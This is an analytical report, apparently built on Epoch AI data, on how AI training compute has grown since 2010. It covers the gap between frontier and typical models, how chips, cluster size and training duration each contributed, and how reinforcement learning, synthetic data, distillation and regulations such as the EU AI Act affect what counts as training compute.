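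Epoch AI reproduced Lohn's result with its top-10 rule, so the two agree that growth slowed around 2018, but they interpret the slowdown differently. Lohn saw an early sign that diminishing returns were discouraging larger models. He calculated from OpenAI's results that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming problems solved from about 64% to 74%, and that even a trillion-dollar model would solve only about 91%. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s. In Epoch AI's interpretation, frontier growth slowed to the pace of notable models as a whole and then continued at about 4x per year.

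Epoch AI's interpretation fits the timing better. Diminishing returns at $100 million might have discouraged developers in 2023, but nobody was spending close to that on a single run in 2018. Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used more than twice GPT-4's compute, also appeared in the same month as Lohn's report.

Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed because developers had been in a "compute overhang" until 2018, meaning that companies and universities had far more computing power than anyone used for a single experiment. Once developers saw that larger neural networks worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing machines. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed better chips and large purpose-built clusters, which took longer to obtain.

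Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it. The record for the largest training run gives it some support. Apart from the AlphaGo programs, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Google's translation system, GNMT, in September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Almost three years later, the largest was an image-recognition network at 8.7 × 10^21. The record then rose more than tenfold in two months, to AlphaStar's 1.1 × 10^23 in October 2019. A plateau just below 10^22 FLOP is what one would expect if developers had run out of spare machines and had to wait for dedicated clusters.

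The plateau also suggests that the slowdown was partly a pause. The record grew about 3.5x per year from GNMT to Gemini Ultra, but about 4.5x per year from AlphaStar to Gemini Ultra. A single kink in 2018 averages a period of almost no growth with the faster growth that followed. This comparison relies on a few record-holders, with all their weaknesses, and can't exclude other causes. For instance, researchers may have had no good use for larger runs until the transformer spread, or developers may have kept some large models private.

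### Retrodicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

As a final check, Epoch AI asked whether growth of 4x or 5x per year from GPT-3 would have predicted the largest models of 2023. This is a retrodiction, a prediction of something that has already happened. The calculation is:

**predicted compute = GPT-3's compute × growth factor^(years since GPT-3)**

GPT-4 appeared 2.8 years after GPT-3, and Gemini Ultra 3.5 years after GPT-3. The table shows the predictions from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, together with two record-setting models that Epoch AI also describes as close to the line.

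| Model | Date | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | At 4x per year | At 5x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the two predictions. The implied growth from GPT-3 is 4.5x per year to GPT-4 and 4.2x per year to Gemini Ultra. The two earlier models fall below both predictions, Megatron-Turing NLG by a factor of more than two. A forecaster who checked the trend in late 2021 would therefore have thought that growth was slowing.

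The match provides only limited support for the 4x to 5x range, because Epoch AI derived that range from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It also had to estimate the compute of both models without the developers' figures. If the GPT-4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the implied growth could be anywhere from 3.0x to 6.7x per year, so the test can't distinguish 4x from 5x.

Epoch AI also made fairer predictions using only the growth rates up to June 2020, which a forecaster could have known when GPT-3 appeared. The notable models' rate of 3.2x per year gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4's date and 1.9 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra's, both about 2.6 times too low. The frontier models' rate of 6.9x per year gives 7 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^26, which are 3.3 and 5.7 times too high.

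Epoch AI considers the actual models reasonably consistent with this wider range. But someone predicting the largest models would naturally have used the frontier rate, and would have been too high both times, by a margin that grew over time. After three and a half years, the error was still less than one order of magnitude, far smaller than the error of OpenAI's 2018 trend.

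## The gap between frontier models and the typical notable model

Since 2020, the largest training runs have used roughly 200 to 450 times as much compute as the typical notable model of their time. In the early 2010s, the ratio was probably around 25 to 50. At current growth rates, the typical notable model uses as much compute as the largest training runs did about four years earlier.

### What the two trend lines follow

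Epoch AI fits its trend for notable models to the logarithm of training compute, so the line follows the geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms converted back into FLOP. The five earliest models in Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010, all from May to September 2010, show how this differs from an ordinary average. Four are vision models that used between 3.5 × 10^14 and 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP. The fifth, a language model from Johns Hopkins University, used 5.4 × 10^16. The ordinary average of the five is 1.2 × 10^16, almost eight times the compute of the largest vision model. The geometric mean, 2.1 × 10^15, and the median, 1.2 × 10^15, describe the group much better.

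*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) applied the top-10 rule to 276 notable models from October 2015 to December 2023, and only 41 qualified for the frontier trend. Epoch AI found that in a median year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

Some notable models use very little compute. PeptideBERT used at least 200,000 times less than was typical for its time, while Gemini Ultra used only about 400 times more than was typical for its own. Budgets and available chips limit how large a training run can be, but a very small model can set a record on a narrow task. These small models pull the geometric mean down, so the median notable model may use a few times more compute than the trend line shows.

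### The size of the gap

In the 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, the trend line for ordinary models reached about 10^22 FLOP in February 2022. The typical values in the table extend from that point in both directions at 4.1x per year, Epoch AI's growth rate for notable models. The other column shows the compute of a leading training run from each date.

| Date | Typical notable model (FLOP) | Leading run | Its compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
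|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | 1.0 × 10^15 | Johns Hopkins language model | 5.4 × 10^16 | about 50 |
| September 2012 | 1.8 × 10^16 | AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | about 25 |
| December 2018 | 1.1 × 10^20 | GNMT (from 2016) | 6.6 × 10^21 | about 60 |
| May 2020 | 9.0 × 10^20 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 350 |
| April 2022 | 1.2 × 10^22 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | about 200 |
| March 2023 | 4.6 × 10^22 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 450 |
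| July 2025 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 400 |

The typical values are points on a smooth line, not medians for each year, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They roughly match the data in the two places where they can be checked. For 2010, for example, the line gives almost the same value as the actual median of the five early models.

The other check uses the number of notable models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI put at 156 in May 2025. Nearly all of them must date from 2022 or later. Stanford HAI counts 308 notable models from 2022 to 2024, and the first months of 2025 would add about 40, so a little under half of the notable models from this period were above 10^23 FLOP. The median is therefore slightly below that level. The line gives 9 × 10^22 FLOP for the middle of the period.

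The ratio for 2018 depends on the AlphaGo programs. Using OpenAI's compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero would raise it from 60 to about 1,400, and the gap would then appear to have narrowed since 2018.

### Whether the gap is still widening

The fitted growth rates suggest a much larger change than the table does. If frontier models had grown 5.3x per year and notable models 4.1x per year from 2010 to 2024, the gap would have widened about 36-fold:

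(5.3 ÷ 4.1)^14 ≈ 36

In the table, the gap widened about eightfold from 2010 to 2025, or 16-fold from AlexNet to Grok 4. Part of this widening probably comes from the top-10 rule. In 2010, a model had to beat the tenth-largest run in a short and patchy record, so fairly ordinary models could count as frontier. The rule became more selective as the number of notable models grew, which would steepen the frontier trend even if the gap between the largest run and the typical model stayed the same.

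This kind of calculation can go badly wrong, as the rates up to mid-2020 show. At 6.9x per year for frontier models and 3.2x for notable ones, the gap would widen about 2,000-fold in ten years. But GPT-3 used only about 350 times as much compute as the typical model in 2020, so the frontier in 2010 would have been at about a sixth of the typical model's compute, which is impossible.

Since 2018, the fitted growth rates have been almost identical, at 4.2x per year for frontier models and 4.1x for notable models as a whole. At those rates, the gap would grow by less than 20% in seven years. The table is consistent with this from 2020 onwards, when the ratio moves between 200 and 450 without a clear trend. But a single growth rate from 2018 hides a roughly sixfold rise in the ratio between 2018 and 2020, when developers resumed scaling up after the plateau of the late 2010s.

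Epoch AI's work on model counts supports the same conclusion. Epoch examined how notable models were distributed below the largest training run in each year from 2010 to 2024, and found large differences between individual years but no clear trend. A steady gap seems to best describe the years since 2020, although a twofold change would be hard to detect.

### Universities and companies

The training compute of frontier models depends on how much a handful of companies are willing to spend on a single run. The compute of the typical notable model used to depend largely on universities but now depends less on them.

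*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) sorted 650 notable models by the kind of institution that developed them. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories developed around 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Companies working without academic partners developed around 81% in 2022.

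The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) identified from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States but used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone one.

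Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to staff as well as money. Running a large cluster takes specialised engineers, while individuals or small teams do most doctoral research. Several leading industry laboratories also belong to or partner with cloud providers, which gives them cheap or free computing time. Some academics also don't want larger runs, because a small improvement to a well-studied method is worth more to a company selling a product than to a researcher looking for a new idea.

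Ordinary research projects differ much less in computing power than record-setting ones. Besiroglu and colleagues collected hardware details from 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best academic set-ups, but many others had hardware similar to a university group's. Having industry members therefore doesn't alone explain a gap of several hundredfold.

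By 2025, universities had almost stopped producing notable models on their own. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted that year, one came from academia alone and five from collaborations between academia and industry, while OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42. The typical notable model of 2025 is therefore a commercial one, perhaps a smaller general model or one from a company with a smaller budget. The record still includes specialised systems trained with far less compute, such as Google DeepMind's weather model FGN, which used less than a hundredth of the typical amount for 2025.

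The shift from universities to companies has probably contributed a little to the growth in the typical model's training compute. Even if universities had developed every notable model in 2010 and companies developed every one now, and the fivefold difference in hardware applied throughout, typical compute would have risen only fivefold, compared with an actual increase of about nine orders of magnitude. Most of the growth must have come from universities and companies each using more compute than before.

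### Typical published research

Most AI research never produces a notable model and uses far less compute than the research that does. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compiled the hardware that researchers reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences. The median peak speed of that hardware rose from about 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, or 1.7x per year. The 2025 figure equals the peak speed of four NVIDIA A100 chips. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more.

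Four chips is also about what academics say they have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Suppose a team ran the median 2025 set-up for 30 days without a break, at full peak speed:

1,248 trillion × 30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP

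No real project would achieve this, but one that did would use only about 1/370 of the typical notable model's compute in mid-2025, and about 1/150,000 of Grok 4's. The same calculation for 2020 gives about a quarter of the typical notable model's compute. The gap below the typical notable model has therefore widened much more since 2020 than the gap between it and frontier models.

The exact figures are uncertain because many papers don't report their hardware. The share that give both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, so the two medians come from somewhat different groups. Many of the papers don't involve training a model from scratch, and a researcher who starts from a model a company has already trained can do useful work on a few GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 NeurIPS papers in 2021 that studied Google's language model BERT or its close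 relatives, more than three times as many as in 2019.

Selecting models for influence probably widens the compute gap between notable and ordinary research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to appear at top venues. A database that selects models for citations and record results would therefore tend to include more work from better-equipped teams.

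### How long the typical model takes to catch up

A constant gap means that the typical model follows the frontier with a constant delay:

**delay in years = log(gap) ÷ log(typical model's growth factor)**

With a 400-fold gap and growth of 4.1x per year, the delay is 4.2 years. If the true gap were three times larger or smaller, the delay would change by only about nine months.

| Run | Released | Typical notable model reaches the same compute | Delay |
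|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | early 2015 | 2.3 years |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | mid-2024 | 4.2 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | mid-2027 | 4.3 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | late 2029 | 4.3 years |

The last two dates assume that typical compute keeps growing 4.1x per year. At that rate, a typical developer with 1/400 of the frontier's compute would reach today's frontier in four years, mainly by spending more. With a fixed budget, the same developer would need about 15 years, because performance per dollar has improved by 1.5x per year.

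The wait is even longer for ordinary research. If the computing power of the median set-up in language-processing papers keeps growing 1.7x per year, running that set-up nonstop for a month will match GPT-3's training compute in about 2034.

### Changes in the record that move the median

The median also depends on which models the database includes, so it can change even when training practices don't. Epoch AI prefers to list the version of a model family that used the most compute, and adds smaller versions only if they are notable themselves. Meta's Llama 2-70B used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and Llama 2-7B used about a tenth of that. Listing both would give a geometric mean of 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the figure for the larger model alone.

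Late additions can have a much larger effect. DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a repackaged copy of the database, reports that the median notable model's compute grew about 44-fold from 2023 to 2024. At 4.1x per year, that growth would take 2.7 years. The copy had just over 2,800 models, so it was probably made before September 2025, while many of the smaller models of 2024 were still missing from the database.

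Later entries raised Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2024 from 61 to 98. If all 37 additions were smaller than most of the original models, the median would be the 49th-largest model instead of the 31st. Because notable models vary so widely in training compute, this would lower the median about 30-fold and erase most of the reported jump. The real additions can't all have been that small, but even a smaller drop would make a one-year change in the median almost useless as evidence of faster growth.

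Another problem with DataHub's chart is that its label gives growth of 3.8x per year from 2010 to 2022, but the line for that period rises only 2.5x per year and starts at about 80 times the median of the five models from 2010.

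## How chips, cluster size and training time each contributed to the growth

More chips account for about 40% of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, longer training for about a third, and faster chips for the rest. Training time is the least likely of the three to keep growing. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and since GPT-4, most of the largest runs with a known duration have lasted around three months.

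### Splitting growth into factors

The hardware formula for training compute (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration) can also divide its growth into parts. Because the factors multiply, a factor's contribution in plain FLOP depends on the order in which one counts. Suppose a developer doubles the number of chips and trains for four times as long, so that compute rises from 1 to 8. If the chips come first, they add 1 and the longer training adds 6. If the longer training comes first, it adds 3 and the chips add 4. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the order stops mattering. An eightfold rise is three doublings, of which the chips provide one and the duration two:

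**share of growth = log(growth of the factor) ÷ log(growth of compute)**

The table applies this to Llama 3.1 405B and two models that appeared four months apart in 2020, GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena. The figures for the 2020 models come from Patterson and colleagues, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the size of Meta's cluster.

| | GPT-3 | Meena | Llama 3.1 405B | Share of rise from GPT-3 | Share of rise from Meena |
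|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 10% | 48% |
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 123 | 989 | 43% | 36% |
| Utilisation | 20% | 34% | 35% | 12% | 0% |
| Duration (days) | 14.8 | 30 | 78 | 35% | 16% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121x in total | 339x in total |

The two comparisons differ sharply because OpenAI already had ten times as many chips for GPT-3 as Google used for Meena, but ran them for only two weeks. Most of the growth after GPT-3 therefore came from faster chips and longer training. The 78-day figure for Llama is calculated as if all 16,384 chips ran throughout. Meta used half as many for part of the run, and Epoch AI lists the duration as 89 days. Using 89 days would shift two or three percentage points of the growth from the number of chips to training time.

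### Epoch AI's decomposition since 2018

A trend fitted to many models depends less on which models are chosen than a comparison of two does. Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to each factor, using 63 models released since 2018 that ranked in the top 10 by training compute and excluding those fine-tuned from another model. It repeated the fits on 500 bootstrap samples.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
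|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Duration | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.65x per year, but the training compute of these models grew 4.17x per year. The two rates differ because some models lack figures for one or more factors, so the three trends were estimated from different sets of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x per year, which is not significantly different from 4.17x.

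Epoch AI's sensitivity tests changed the shares somewhat. Using the top 5 models instead of the top 10 raised the median share for the number of chips from 0.40 to 0.48, although the difference was not statistically significant. Starting the analysis in 2017 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x per year. Because chip speed jumps with each new generation of chips rather than rising smoothly, Epoch AI also fitted a stepped curve and found no significant difference in annual growth.

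Data on AI clusters support this result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the ten leading clusters grew 2.5x per year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6x. If training compute grows 4.2x per year, other factors must contribute about 1.7x. Epoch AI's figure of 1.53x per year for training duration, combined with a slight rise in utilisation, would be just enough.

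That rise in utilisation is doubtful, though. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, which suggested growth of 1.1x per year (90% CI: 1.0x to 1.2x), or about 7% of the total growth, and it left utilisation out of its main analysis. Individual runs show no steady improvement. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, Google reached 46% utilisation with PaLM in 2022. Meta reached 43% on Llama 3.1 405B with 8,192 chips and 41% with 16,384. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

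A fast chip can train models quickly even at low utilisation. At 21% utilisation, a B300 delivers about 470 trillion of its peak 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than the 380–430 trillion that Meta got from each H100. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so rising utilisation could never have driven exponential growth for long.

Training costs have grown more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier run had grown 2.4x per year since 2016 (90% CI: 2.0x to 2.9x), and a check based on cloud rental prices gave 2.5x. Both figures are close to the growth in chip-hours implied by the decomposition (1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6x per year), so developers seem to have paid about the same per chip-hour while chips got faster. Epoch AI now puts cost growth at 3.5x per year and compute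 growth at 5x. The ratio between them, about 1.4, is close to the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar.

### How much longer training has contributed

Epoch AI separately analyzed 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release, and found that training time had grown 1.4x per year (90% CI: 1.3x to 1.5x). It also repeated that longer training had contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Yet on a logarithmic scale, 1.4x is only about a fifth of 5x, Epoch AI's annual growth rate for training compute in the same kind of model. The next table shows the steps between the two shares.

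| Growth in duration | Growth in compute | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53x (top 10, since 2018) | 3.65x (product of the three fitted factors) | 33% |
| 1.53x | 4.17x (measured directly, same models) | 30% |
| 1.53x | 5x (top-5 language models, since 2020) | 26% |
| 1.4x (top-5 language models, since 2020) | 5x | 21% |

Slightly more than half of the difference comes from the compute growth rate in the denominator. The rest comes from which models and years the duration trend covers. Several of the largest runs of 2018 and 2019 were very short, which makes a trend that starts in 2018 steeper. Epoch AI lists 1.2 days for a translation model from Facebook and Google in August 2018, five days for RoBERTa and six for Google's image-recognition model Noisy Student. For language models since 2020, a fifth is the better figure, because both of its growth rates describe the same kind of model over roughly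 the same years.

Even a fifth may be too high for the years since GPT-4. The same list gives these durations for some of the largest runs:

| Model | Released | Duration (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

Training duration rose sixfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and then stopped rising. Compute still grew about 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or 4.3x per year, and that growth must have come entirely from more chips, faster chips or better utilisation. Exceptions include Falcon-180B, which took 180 days to train in 2023, and possibly GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI's range extends to 165 days. Few developers have disclosed a duration since, so durations could have started rising again without outsiders noticing.

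### Why very long runs become uneconomic

A developer that starts a long run commits to the chips and algorithms available at the time. A competitor that starts later can buy better chips for the same money, use better algorithms, and still finish on the same day. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this tradeoff to calculate how long a run should last for a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline.

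If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, delaying the start of a training run by a day makes the remaining training more productive, in proportion to *g*, but shortens the run by a day. The improvement outweighs the lost day only when the run is longer than 1 ÷ *g* years.

With chips alone, improving at 0.28 per year, the longest worthwhile run was 3.6 years. Algorithms improve much faster, and they shorten the limit considerably. Epoch AI's 2025 update assumes that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35x per year and that algorithmic progress is equivalent to 3x more compute per year:

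1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% confidence interval is wide (6.1 to 14.2 months), mostly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 2x to 6x. If training time keeps growing 1.4x per year, frontier language models will reach the limit in about May 2027 (90% CI: August 2025 to September 2029). That date comes from the fitted trend, which is higher than most of the recent training times in the table. If training time instead grew at the same rate from Grok 3's 90 days, it would not reach 8.6 months until spring 2028.

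The same calculation suggests that developers gain less from longer runs than the increase in compute would indicate. Extending a 90-day run to 8.6 months nearly triples its compute. But if the deadline is fixed, the developer has to start almost six months earlier, with worse chips and algorithms, and the net gain is only about 1.5x. Going somewhat over the limit also makes little difference, since a year-long run would be only about 6% less productive than the optimum.

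Sevilla and colleagues assume that developers buy their chips and work towards a deadline. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity would do better to wait and train briefly on many more chips. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tested the theory on past runs. Their lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but the post found no evidence that developers choose durations this way. The nine-month figure is therefore more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction of how long developers will train.

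OpenAI exceeded it once, with the 296-day run for OpenAI Five. The second version used less compute and played better, roughly as the theory would predict.

### Larger clusters and several sites

If training runs stopped getting longer and the other factors kept their pace, compute growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x per year (5 ÷ 1.4). After three years, the largest run would use 2.7 times less compute than on the old trend.

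To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.4x per year instead of 1.7x. Because chips are also getting faster, the computing power of the largest clusters would then grow 3.3x per year, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows 2.5x. A few developers could keep this up for a while by getting a larger share of the chips or using more of their existing ones for a single run.

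Developers would also need somewhere to put the chips. A single site may not be able to get several gigawatts from the local grid, so they can spread a training run over multiple sites. This removes one limit on the number of chips, but doesn't add a new factor to the formula for training compute.

The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange and combine their calculated parameter changes, and all make the same update before starting the next batch. Chips may sit idle during the exchange.

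Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4, and take about 100 days. Very large batches bring diminishing returns, so the run would still need about 1.8 million updates, or one about every five seconds. Epoch AI calculated that each exchange between sites would take less than a quarter of a second, adding at most five days to the run. It estimated that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres.

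The example suggests that distance is not a serious obstacle, though Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Links between sites can fail, the software is more complicated, and each site needs its own permits.

Google has trained models across more than one facility. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google used several data centres for the first Gemini model, although their number and the distances between them are unknown. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the work between nearby buildings. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the company uses distant sites because of the availability of land and power, and that the network will cut training jobs from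 several months to weeks. If developers use the extra chips mainly to finish sooner, total compute per run will grow less than the size of the combined cluster suggests.

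## What counts as training compute since reasoning models arrived in 2024

For years, the choice of which training stages to count barely changed estimates of a model's training compute. Pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to an Epoch AI article written with contributors from Google DeepMind. Leaving out the other stages therefore lowered the total by a tenth at most, much less than the usual error in an estimate. Today, two reasonable rules for which stages to count can give totals for the same model that differ several-fold.

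### What changed with o1

OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train such models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each maths or programming problem many times and a program or a second model scores the attempts.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal with little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from January 2025, solved about 10% of the problems in a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and that using the same extra compute for more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Some of o1's gain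 came from reasoning for longer when answering, which uses inference compute rather than training compute.

At about the same time, it also became more common for developers to train models on text written by other models, distill small models from larger ones, and build several releases on one pretrained base. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this improvement because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

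### The case for and against each item

Almost everyone agrees that the parameter updates in reinforcement learning count as training compute, since they change the model in the same way as pretraining does. It is more debatable whether to count the compute used to generate the text the model learns from. Generating this text is inference, and the developer throws much of it away. But the model would have nothing to learn from without it, so excluding it would omit a necessary part of the training. The same question applied to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, when self-play made up more than 99% of its compute.

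For language models, the answer depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the model writes *a* tokens for each one that the developer trains on, then:

**share of reinforcement-learning compute used for writing = 2a ÷ (2a + 6)**

Generating a model's attempts at problems accounts for 25% of the compute used for generation and training if the developer trains on every attempt once, and 77% if it trains on only one in ten. Developers may also train separate reward models to score the attempts, which can involve generating millions of responses. Epoch AI notes that existing rules omit this compute.

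**Synthetic data.** GPT-4o wrote much of the training text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, which it considers an extreme case. The argument for counting such work is that the developer is using compute to improve the model, just as it would by training for longer. The argument against is partly practical, because a developer can use one synthetic dataset for ten models and outsiders rarely know how much text it generated or discarded. It's also hard to say where data generation ends. Moonshot AI used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes, and other developers use models to filter and grade text that people wrote.

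A distilled model's training compute depends on whether the count includes the training of its teacher, the model it learns from. In the strict form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. If BERT's training counts too, DistilBERT's total is about 34 times higher.

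That higher total better reflects the compute needed to produce such a model from nothing, but it is a poor measure of what the student's developer did, especially if someone else trained the teacher. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Few people would add Claude's training compute to MiniMax's total, but the exchanges presumably saved MiniMax some compute. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid counting it repeatedly, but each student's share would then fall whenever the developer trained another one.

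When a model is made by continuing to pretrain an older base model, its total training compute should include the base model's original run. The main objection is that analysts who add up a company's releases would then count that run more than once.

**Failed runs and experiments** have the strongest case for exclusion, at least when the purpose is to compare models. An experiment usually informs several later models, so there is no clear way to assign it to one. Counting experiments would also make a model from a wasteful developer look larger than an identical one from an efficient developer. However, developers need experiments to find out what works, and a newcomer without the results would have to repeat many of them.

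### One model under different rules

Suppose a developer has already released a base model with 100 billion active parameters. The developer trains the base further, applies reinforcement learning, and uses synthetic data from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 trillion tokens, and the developer trains on half of them. The figure for experiments is an assumption.

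| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Continued pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing attempts | 2 × 100 billion × 20 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
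| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's pretraining | 6 × 400 billion × 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.55 × 10^26 |
| Failed runs and experiments | assumed | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.55 × 10^26 |

Counting only the new work on this release (continued pretraining and reinforcement learning) gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The broadest total is about 20 times that. How analysts count written attempts and synthetic data changes the total by less than a third, though much of the debate is about this. Including the teacher changes it far more, because the teacher is a larger model that had its own full pretraining run.

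### The rules in use

Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training compute without weighting either, and leaves out synthetic data generation. It would therefore list the hypothetical model at about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule is less clear about practice text, which is both part of post-training and a kind of generated data. Epoch AI's low figure for AlphaGo Zero suggests it hasn't always counted self-play.

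The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Its recitals describe this as the computation used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and list pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. By this definition, the hypothetical model's training compute is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The recitals don't mention the compute used to train a teacher model.

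The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a model provider's obligations if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, the new work uses 72% as much compute as the original pretraining, so a second company that did this work would take on those obligations.

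US rules have mostly been narrower than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not count synthetic data generation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention data generation, so on a plain reading the hypothetical model's total would be close to Epoch AI's.

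In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. It did not add the teacher's compute to the student's. The hypothetical student would probably have qualified, because its teacher's training compute exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under this rule, a regulator would not have to divide the teacher's compute among its students, but would still have to find out which teacher the developer used.

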